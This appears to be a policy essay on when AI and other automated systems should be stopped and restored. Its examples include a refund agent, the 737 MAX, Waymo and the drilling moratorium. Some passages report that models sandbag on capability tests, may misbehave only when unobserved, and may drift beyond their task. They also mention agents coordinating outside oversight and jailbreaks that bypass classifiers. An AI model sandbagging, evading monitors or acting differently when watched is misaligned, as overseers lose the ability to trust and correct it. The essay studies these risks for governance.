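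The insurer's limit therefore sets the cap. If another insurer offered to cover refunds of up to $500, the board's limit would still keep the cap below that. Under the board's limit, the 800 wrong refunds could average no more than $187.50, which allows a cap of about $335 if the average rises steadily with the cap. Asking the client to allow $1,000 would not raise the cap.

The company could also satisfy the board with a $500 cap if it cut the agent's work to about 28,800 refunds a year or reduced the error rate to about 1.4%. Or staff could approve the larger refunds.

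A requirement on one part of the scope can also limit another. Suppose the agent refuses one request for every ten it pays, and reviewing each refusal takes ten minutes. Reviewing 4,000 refusals takes about 670 hours a year. If the company has only that much staff time, the consumer rule limits the agent to 40,000 refunds a year. Hiring another reviewer would raise that limit only to 50,000, because the loss at a $250 cap would then reach the board's $150,000 limit.

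None of these limits protects the company from a sudden fault. If the agent paid 5,000 refunds of $240 in one night, it would lose the company $1.2 million without breaking the $250 cap. A ceiling of 300 refunds a day, nearly three times the usual number, would limit the loss to $75,000 a day.

Another way to limit the damage, Perez suggests, is to delay when an action becomes final. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, for example, or a computer could keep deleted files recoverable. The refund company might hold refunds over $150 for a day so that staff could cancel mistakes. Perez would delay only actions that could do enough harm to justify it, and would make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

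The restriction that keeps a system out of use can differ from place to place. In November 2026, an order from the California DMV kept Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways, while the company's own pause kept them off freeways in Phoenix and Miami. Waymo would not say how long its pause would last (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). If the DMV lifted its order, freeway rides in Phoenix would still not resume until Waymo ended its pause.

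### The steps of a return

Now suppose the refund agent starts paying some customers twice, and the company switches it off. A careful return has six steps.

1. Find the cause. The logs show that the agent repeats a payment when the payment service takes more than ten seconds to confirm the first one.
2. Make a fix. The company could give each refund a unique number and have the payment service reject any number it has already paid. Or it could instruct the agent to wait longer.
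3. Test the fix. Staff replay the cases that went wrong, then try new ones with slow confirmations.
4. Satisfy someone other than the operator. The client or an outside auditor examines the logs and test results, and can refuse.
5. Restart with a smaller scope, such as a few small refunds a day.
6. Widen the scope as evidence builds up.

The fourth step matters because the operator loses money while the system is off, so it has a reason to accept weak evidence. In June 2026, Waymo judged its own fix for freeway driving. Its cars returned to freeways in July but were off them again in November.

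The first step sometimes cannot be completed in a reasonable time. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents. It let airlines resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method, before investigators had finished. This is reasonable when the fix would contain the harm whatever the cause. Unique refund numbers would do this, because they block a second payment even if the company has misread its logs. Telling the agent to wait longer would help only if slow confirmations were the cause.

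Anthropic followed most of these steps when it returned its Fable model to use on 1 July 2026. The fix was a new classifier, and the related Mythos model had an earlier, limited restart. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so of the old safeguards too, it is hard to tell how much the new classifier contributed to the government's decision. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

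Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a bypass had to be to justify a stop, or what would count as a repair. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use the same scores to decide when a model may return.

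Perez finds that none of the forty AI laws and policies surveyed says who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Perez proposes that emergency orders name the conditions for resuming service and the person or body that can certify that they have been met. The orders would also expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that they were necessary.

Automatic expiry protects an operator from an order that officials have forgotten or no longer want to defend. But it could also put a dangerous system back in use because an understaffed regulator, which usually has less evidence than the operator, missed a deadline. A fixed review date would avoid much of that risk if the order stayed in force until someone made a decision.

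### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the most complete model for returning a system to service. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres, such as those near a stall, the engines made the controls feel lighter than regulations allowed. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

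MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, the sensor gave false readings and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to correct the software, but it did not ground the plane. Until the software was corrected, safety depended on pilots recognising the fault and reacting in time. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people.

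China, Europe and then the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second crash. The FAA waited for satellite data and wreckage that suggested a link between the two crashes. Its order set no end date. Boeing at first expected the plane to return within weeks, but the American grounding lasted 20 months.

The FAA (2020) identified seven problems and required a correction for each.

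| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate again and again | It can activate only once each time the plane's angle becomes too steep |
| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | A limit leaves pilots enough control to raise the nose |
| Crews struggled to recognise the failure and respond | Eight new or revised procedures, and new training |
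| A warning that the sensors disagreed did not work on some planes | The warning works on every plane |
| A rare computer fault could also move the tail wrongly | A monitor detects and stops wrong commands |
| A repair shop had miscalibrated a sensor | An extra check after repairs, and a sensor test on every plane before it returns |

The sixth problem had not caused either crash. Reviewers found it by examining everything else that could make the tail move in the same way. They also found wires so close together that damage to one bundle could have had the same effect, and Boeing had to separate them. A review that corrected only MCAS would have left other possible causes of a similar accident.

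According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), tests of how the new software handled failures began in 2019 and continued until August 2020, partly because Boeing changed the design to use two flight computers at once. Airline crews tried the procedures in a simulator in December 2019, and FAA pilots flew the modified plane in the summer of 2020. The agency then took public comments on the changes and on pilot training. It approved the design on 17 November 2020 and lifted the grounding order the next day.

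FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. A board of experts who had played no part in approving the original plane checked Boeing's corrections. The outside check mattered because the FAA had approved the faulty design and so was partly judging its own work.

Other countries decided for themselves when the plane could return. In the days after the grounding, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set four conditions (listed by the travel news service GTP, 2021). Investigators had to understand the accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes and make them compulsory, EASA had to complete its own wider review of the design, and crews had to be trained. None of these conditions set a date or required a final accident report, so Europe could approve the plane in January 2021 while Ethiopia's investigation was still under way. Chinese airlines did not resume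 passenger flights with it until January 2023.

EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes a return with a reduced scope. The agency banned the 737 MAX from a type of approach that needs especially precise navigation, because it was not fully satisfied with the results of its simulator tests of sensor failures. Each plane had to make a flight without passengers before its first commercial service, and Boeing had to review the crew's warning system within a year of the return. Boeing also planned to monitor every 737 MAX flight around the clock, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020).

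Flying, an aviation magazine, reported that victims' families and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader criticised the FAA's review and its ties to Boeing. The return to service covered only what the reviewers had examined. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded planes with that type of panel for about three weeks. The panel was unrelated to MCAS, but EASA had warned in 2021 that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods went beyond that system.

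AI developers can follow the same order of steps more easily than they can produce the same kind of evidence. MCAS followed rules that engineers had written, so a reviewer could read the new rules and confirm that they allowed only one activation, but nobody can read a language model's numerical weights and confirm that it will never pay a refund twice. The operator has to rely mainly on tests unless it can put the fix in ordinary software outside the model, as with the unique refund numbers.

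### How much evidence a return needs

Suppose the refund company cannot change the payment service and can only give the agent new instructions. It runs the agent many times and sees no double payments. It then needs to work out from those runs how rare double payments must be.

If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

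$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. After $n$ clean trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean trials.

The confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that an agent is safe once it has passed also depends on what the company knew about it beforehand.

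The table shows how long the trials would take at the agent's normal speed of about 110 refunds a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 110 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 75 years |

This test often rejects good systems. An agent that double-pays one refund in 30,000 is three times better than the company requires, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. The company could plan a longer test that allows one failure, which takes about 47,000 trials. It must choose the test before it starts, because if it extends the test each time the agent fails, it will eventually pass agents that it should reject.

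Developers can also adjust a system to pass a test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) assumes that they may already have calibrated the system this way. The refund agent could get a perfect record by sending every difficult case to staff, so the client should ask how many cases it handled alone.

#### Simulation and repeated cases

A company can run 30,000 simulated refunds in far less than nine months. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers enough testing feasible when developers can automate the tests or are highly confident that a simulation is realistic. It treats driverless cars as a harder case because they constantly interact with many different environments. Even a simulated shop will include slow payment confirmations only if somebody thought to add them.

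The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the company makes 30,000 trials by running 3,000 cases ten times each with trivial changes, and the agent treats all ten versions alike, the company has in effect run only 3,000 trials and can claim only a rate below 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this problem for software, including driverless cars. In its analysis, confidence in a system's record depends partly on whether failures came singly or in a row, so a company should report the order of its results as well as the totals.

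Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and notes that models often suspect they are being tested. One answer is to have the agent process real requests without the power to pay. It proposes a refund, staff decide, and the company checks whether the agent would have paid twice. Because the payment service never responds to the agent, this would not reveal a fault triggered by slow confirmations.

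#### Rare events and attackers

Suppose slow confirmations affect one refund in 1,000, and the agent pays twice in a tenth of those cases, for an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 refunds would contain about three slow confirmations and would probably show no failures. If the company instead deliberately created 300 slow confirmations, it would expect 30 double payments and would almost certainly find the fault.

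Targeted tests therefore need far fewer cases when the company knows what to look for. If all 300 slow cases were clean, the failure rate in those cases would be below about 1%. Since they make up only one refund in 1,000, they would cause a double payment in fewer than one refund in 100,000. The calculation doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, which is one reason to keep watching a system after it returns.

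If a classifier blocks a known technique 99% of the time, an attacker can keep trying or look for another technique. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such attacks. A regulator deciding whether to let a model return after a bypass therefore needs to ask how often the old bypass still works, how much harm the next one could do, and how quickly the company would notice it.

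#### A changed model restarts the count

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* explains that test results support a claim about reliability only if they come from the same version of the software. A new model may avoid the old one's mistakes but make different ones, so 30,000 trials of the old model without a failure do not show that the new model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

If the agent's provider replaces the model every three months, the agent will pay about 10,000 refunds with each version. Even if it never pays the same refund twice, live use alone cannot show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. The company could ask the provider to keep the old version running, but might then miss security fixes. It could also test each new version in simulation, though simulation has its own weaknesses.

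Results from earlier versions still have some value. Engineers estimate how reliable the next version will be by modelling how failures have changed over successive versions. A company can reasonably expect a small change to have small effects, but it should test that assumption. The aviation authorities avoided the problem by approving one version, and EASA named the exact flight-control software that every 737 MAX had to install.

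### Restoring scope in stages

The refund company could restart its agent at full scope or in stages. The table gives one possible plan. The last column shows how long each stage would take to produce 3,000 refunds.

| Stage | Refunds a day | Cap per refund | Most it could overpay in a day | Time to reach 3,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | $50 | $550 | 9 months |
| Second | 55 | $150 | $8,250 | 8 weeks |
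| Full scope | 110 | $250 | $27,500 | 4 weeks |

The main reason to bring the agent back in stages is that the fix may not have worked. Suppose the agent still pays one refund in 100 twice, and the company finds out three weeks later, when customers' bank statements arrive. At full scope, the agent would have made about 23 double payments by then. In the first stage it would have made two, each for $50 or less.

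The benefit of restarting in stages depends on how quickly the company detects faults. If it checked its payments every evening, it would probably catch the fault after one or two double payments at either speed. Stages would then save little beyond the difference in the size of each refund. A company can therefore restart faster if it has good monitoring, but should go slowly if it learns of faults only from complaints.

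A limited restart also tests a system on real cases that a simulation may lack, and a regulator may agree to it earlier than to a full return. The 737 MAX also returned gradually, but because each plane first needed modifications and a sensor test, and each pilot needed training. The FAA had lifted its grounding order for the whole fleet at once.

One argument against restarting in stages is that a small restart can catch a fix that has plainly failed, but can't show that a rare failure is gone. In the table's last column, the first stage would take nine months to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and more than seven years to rule out 1 in 10,000. Waiting in the first stage for that evidence would be little better than leaving the agent off.

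Success at one stage may also be weak evidence of success at the next. An agent that handles $50 refunds well may not cope with the disputes that come with $250 ones, and a driverless car can spend months on quiet streets without meeting a closed freeway lane. Some faults appear only at scale, such as a server that fails when a whole fleet contacts it at once. Each stage should therefore include some of the conditions that caused the original fault, with staff ready to step in.

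Restoring a system slowly can also harm people. If a hospital's software finds urgent scans faster than staff can, patients lose out while the hospital restores it one ward at a time. When a system is safer than what replaces it, a long first stage needs a stronger justification than it would for a shop's refund system. A staged return also exposes some people to the system before others. The shop could start with customers who agree to take part, but pedestrians cannot opt out of a robotaxi trial.

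A staged restart can also create pressure to continue. Once the company has told its client that the agent will be back at full scope by Christmas, a manager who sees one double payment in November has a reason to dismiss it as a coincidence. Before the restart, the company should write down how many refunds the agent must process without error to move up a stage, and what would move it back down. One double payment could return it to the previous stage until someone outside the team that runs it has checked the logs.

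## Stops that come too late, go too far or conflict

A rule that sends a refund agent back a stage after one double payment will sometimes hold back a good agent, while a looser rule will sometimes leave a bad one running. Everyone who can stop an AI system risks both errors, and guarding against one usually makes the other more likely.

People make both errors even with simple machines. Greater Anglia, a British train company cited by Perez, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Pilots tend to err the other way. They are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but a study cited by Perez found that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

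### A rule for stopping

Suppose an AI system may be about to cause $20 million of harm, and pausing it to check would cost $500,000. The table shows what each choice costs.

| | The system is faulty | The system is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it running | $20 million | Nothing |
| Pause it | $500,000 | $500,000 |

As with the hotel chain's booking agent, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of the pause divided by the harm it would prevent. Here that threshold is $500,000 / $20 million, or 2.5%. At that threshold, 39 in 40 pauses will be unnecessary on average, but the 40 pauses together cost $20 million, the same as the one disaster they prevent. Frequent false alarms are therefore not in themselves a sign of overreach.

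The rule leaves out several things, including that the operator can often restrict the system instead of pausing it. Suppose a restriction costs $50,000 and prevents 80% of the harm. At a 2% chance of a fault, a full pause costs $100,000 more than it saves, while the restriction saves $270,000 more than it costs. The full pause becomes the better choice only when the chance of a fault is above about 11%, because it costs $450,000 more than the restriction and prevents only another $4 million of harm if there is a fault.

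The rule also treats every loss as if it could be repaid. A company can compensate customers for a wrongful pause and restart the system, but it can't undo a death or recall leaked medical records. A crude correction is to multiply the estimated value of irreversible harm. Doubling the $20 million, for example, would lower the threshold to 1.25%. Nobody knows the right multiple, but using none treats permanent losses as no worse than temporary ones.

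The rule also leaves out who bears the losses. A $500,000 pause might cost half a million customers a dollar each, while the harm would cost 100 people $200,000 each. Many people would want to pause even if the chance of harm were below 2.5%, especially if those 100 people never agreed to the risk.

### Why the warning may come late

The chance of a fault is usually the hardest number to estimate. An agent may drift beyond its task in small steps, none of which would justify a stop on its own. Perez cites a study in which a monitor that looked for such drift caught about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened.

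A good safety record can also be misleading. Perez draws on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that a more capable system may misbehave only where it expects not to be caught. If so, a fall in incidents might mean that the danger had become harder to see.

Perez's incident study suggests that AI systems that cause harm often aren't stopped, since four in five of the recorded incidents involved no stop. It can't show how often people switch off harmless systems, because the database only records harm.

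### Sending passengers back to human drivers

The case against quick stops is strongest when the system is safer than whatever would replace it. Regulators may have to face the victims of a dangerous self-driving car they left on the road, but nobody can identify the people who would have been spared by a safe car they banned. Officials therefore have a reason to stop more than they should after a visible failure.

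Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American states' road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants regulators to rely on data from millions of miles and not to overreact to "a single viral video".

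The largest set of figures comes from Waymo itself, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77.

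These rates allow a rough estimate of the harm from suspending the whole service. In an earlier update, Waymo said its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week and prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. A two-week suspension would move some 8 million miles to human drivers. At these rates, they would have about 25 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars would over the same distance, one or two of them serious. A regulator applying the stopping rule would suspend the whole service only if it expected the fault to do more harm than that in the same two weeks.

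Independent researchers have confirmed much of Waymo's safety advantage, though they depend on crash reports and mileage that the company supplies. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, examined 736 crashes of automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes that met that standard was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

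ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own figure. Its rate of all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that driverless cars' crashes look mild partly because about half of the cars had nobody inside. Among the more serious crashes Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had people in it, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

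Empty cars therefore explain part of the safety record that people might otherwise credit to good driving. They matter less when estimating the harm from a suspension, because a human-driven taxi always carries a driver who could be hurt. The estimate of 25 crashes still looks too high, because some passengers would take a train or stay at home, and the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, whom a taxi company would try not to employ.

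The figures are of little use in judging California's November order, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars had been driving into closed lanes. The DMV kept the cars on local streets, which preserved the benefit that Waymo's data support.

Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, said in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that self-driving cars should meet "a higher standard". This is partly justified because a software fault can affect a whole fleet on the same day and pedestrians have no say in the risk. But if a higher standard keeps a safer car off the road, people will be injured. It makes more sense to demand that companies fix known faults quickly than to suspend a whole service for being imperfect.

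### The drilling moratorium

Some stops cover a whole industry because one company's equipment fails. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an oil spill that lasted almost three months. On 28 May the US Interior Department suspended new deepwater drilling for six months, including work on 33 wells that already had permits. Companies that served the rigs, led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, sued on 7 June, and Judge Martin Feldman blocked the suspension 15 days later.

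In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, Feldman (2010) accepted that the department could suspend drilling that threatened serious harm, but criticised it for not analysing the danger at the 33 wells or considering a narrower measure, such as suspending each rig until it met new safety rules. Outside experts had reviewed a draft that proposed a moratorium on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, but the final order applied from 500 feet. The department also implied that those experts supported its moratorium, although eight of them publicly opposed it.

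Feldman asked whether all airplanes were a danger because one was. David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, used the same comparison to defend the moratorium. He argued in the group's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause.

Whether one machine's failure justifies stopping the others depends on whether they share its fault. Regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX because they all had the same software. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Interior Department banned drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped rigs belonging to different companies. The department had some evidence of a common weakness, because the blades that cut the drill pipe to seal a leaking well had failed on three of six rigs tested. But it had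 not explained how this justified a ban on all drilling at those depths.

Copies of one AI model are more alike than any two aircraft, so a serious fault in one copy is a good reason to stop them all. Models from different companies are more like the rigs, so stopping every model would require evidence that they share a weakness. Feldman's objection could also be made to China's freeze on driverless-car permits after Baidu's outage, because the freeze held back companies whose cars had not stalled.

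The drilling companies' victory was brief, because on 12 July the department replaced its order with one that was the same "in scope and substance" but gave fuller reasons and more evidence (Southwick, 2013, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*). It lifted the new moratorium on 12 October, a few weeks early. Feldman held the department in contempt of court and awarded the companies about $530,000 in costs and fees. The appeals court reversed this because the injunction barred the department only from enforcing the May order, not from issuing another.

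The lawsuit therefore improved the government's explanation more than it changed the outcome. Feldman's ruling is also a weak precedent for AI companies, because it was a trial court's preliminary ruling and the appeals court dismissed the government's appeal without deciding whether the ruling was right.

Stops like this can do lasting economic harm. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, and cites an article's estimate of about 60,000 lost jobs. The spill and the stricter safety rules that followed would probably have eliminated some of those jobs anyway.

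### When veto holders disagree

A state may restrict AI while the national government promotes it. The Trump administration has lobbied to block most state regulation of AI, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But companies still have to obey a state's restriction there unless Congress or a court overrides it. A proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025, after Anthropic had called it "too blunt", as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports.

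The best argument for a single national rule is that a company may find it easier to apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, leaving people in the other 49 states under a restriction they had no vote on. The best argument for state rules is that Congress has not passed a national one.

A customer may also demand a use that its supplier refuses, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The refusal covers only the supplier's own product, so it ends the practice only if the other capable suppliers refuse too. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal.

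Sometimes one organisation stops a system and nobody else knows. Hugging Face stopped the July break-in without knowing whose agents were behind it, so it could protect only itself. Perez cites an outside investigation that found about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up. OpenAI was best placed to stop the agents at the source, but took four days to recognise them as its own. Any other company the agents attacked in those four days would have had no warning.

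Authorities can inform each other by publishing their stops. When China grounded the 737 MAX, other regulators knew at once and could reconsider their own positions. Europe and the United States followed within two days. California's order to Waymo became public only six days after it took effect. A shared register of stops would help other authorities and operators of the same system, though it could spread mistakes if regulators copied each other without checking the evidence.

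### When everyone waits for someone else

A danger can also persist because everyone expects someone else to deal with it. A hospital may assume that its software vendor is watching for errors, while the vendor assumes that the hospital would complain about any.

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose $n$ organisations can each stop a system, and one stop is enough. Stopping it costs $c$ for whoever acts, and each organisation gains $b$ if anyone does. If each acts with probability $q$, the chance that none of the others acts is $(1-q)^{n-1}$. An organisation has no reason to prefer acting to waiting when that chance equals $c/b$. In that equilibrium, the chance that nobody at all acts is

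$$(1-q)^n = (c/b)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

If the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit, a single organisation that knows it is alone will always act. With two organisations, there is a 4% chance that neither acts, and with five, there is about a 13% chance that none does. Giving more organisations a veto can therefore make a stop less likely.

People are often less passive than this model suggests. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But a bystander can see that nobody else is helping, whereas a regulator may not know whether the supplier is already working on a complaint.

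One solution is to make a single organisation responsible for deciding by a deadline and let the others keep their vetoes as a backup. Korea's emergency shutdown power doesn't assign that responsibility, because any central government agency may use it and none has to.

### Who should have the last word on powerful models

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law. After the June order against its models, Anthropic asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as Perez notes. In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories and agreeing on checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day.

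In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei raises one of the best objections to this approach, comparing political institutions to Tolkien's talking tree Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. A legal process may be too slow for an emergency, and it needs officials who can judge the evidence. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Perez also points out that the September proposals concern the pace of development and do not settle who may stop a model already in use.

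A law can partly meet the objection about speed by letting officials issue an order first and justify it afterwards, as aviation law does. The regulator would still need enough expert staff to get the first decision right.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" that would make companies ask Washington for permission to release models, MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest companies, comes to control the rules meant to restrain it.

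Sacks's argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives, because a rule sincerely intended to improve safety could still protect the biggest companies from competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

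Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", according to Fortune (2026). For example, a law can exempt small developers by applying only above a threshold of computing power or revenue. The better reply is that companies needed the government's permission even without such a law. In June, officials used a private letter and an informal request to decide who could use the newest models. Well-connected companies probably do better under that arrangement than under published rules. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) found investors and executives asking for rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

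OpenAI's Sam Altman objected to the government choosing which organisations could have access. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", The Straits Times reports. Officials with that power could reward their allies, and a small company might never find out why it was left off the list.

The best reply to Altman's objection is that officials who cannot let some customers in before others have to give access to everyone or to no one. If they chose no one, organisations that defend power grids would lose access along with possible attackers. Companies pick customers too. Perez notes that Anthropic's programme for cyber-defenders began in April with about fifty partner organisations. Altman's objection is more convincing against secret lists than against published criteria, which would let an excluded company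 argue that it qualifies.

Some people would rather rely on liability and markets, so that developers release what they choose, pay for the harm they cause and lose customers if they are careless. Officials would not have to predict which models are dangerous, and start-ups would not need permission to release theirs. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so a developer that could cause damage far exceeding its assets has too little reason to pause. Victims would also have to prove which company's model had harmed them.

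Voters are better placed to approve the rules for stopping AI models than to judge whether a particular model is dangerous now. A vote takes months, voters cannot see classified evidence, and a model's users and potential victims live in many countries. Supporters of direct democratic control would still let the people exposed to a risk decide, as League City's voters did with the plate-reading cameras. A public vote would give a stop more legitimacy than an order from a company or an unelected official.

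### Safeguards against misuse

Whoever has the last word could use it to punish a critic or help a competitor. The table compares four safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Stops that lack evidence or hide their motive | The Interior Department gave fuller reasons after losing in court | Details may help attackers |
| Time limit | Orders that outlast the danger | The US environmental regulator's emergency orders last up to 60 days | A dangerous system may return because officials missed a deadline |
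| Appeal | Mistakes and abuse by the original decision-maker | Feldman blocked the first drilling moratorium | It may take longer than the stop itself |
| Independent evidence | Decisions based on claims that only one side can check | Outside experts reviewed Boeing's corrections to the 737 MAX | Experts may rely on the company for access |

Appeals do little against short stops. Hornbeck waited 15 days for a first ruling, even though the judge sped up the hearing, and the controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days. A ruling on that schedule would have come after Anthropic had lost most of the business that the order cost it.

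Published reasons for a stop help from the first day, and they make an appeal more useful because the company knows what it has to answer. If the details would help attackers, the authority could give the full reasons to the company and an independent reviewer and publish only a summary.

Independent evidence is useful only if officials keep to what the experts approved. In the drilling case, officials added the blanket moratorium after the experts had finished their review, so experts should also see the final recommendation. Tests designed by outsiders have limits too. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories could "game" the benchmarks regulators use.

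The law must also settle how much of this has to happen before a stop. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site, because the Labor Secretary has to ask a court for an order. The environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order when there is no time to sue. Emergency orders suit AI agents better, since an attack like the one on Hugging Face could be over before a court arranged a hearing. After the stop, the authority should have to give its reasons within days and submit its evidence for independent review.

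These safeguards make less sense for private vetoes, because it would be unreasonable to make every customer who drops a chatbot publish the reasons or hear an appeal. Suppliers of models and cloud computing are different, because a sudden cut-off can disrupt a business that cannot easily switch, as Windsurf found when it lost most of its direct access to Claude. Contracts could require such suppliers to give notice, reasons and a chance to object, except when waiting would be dangerous.
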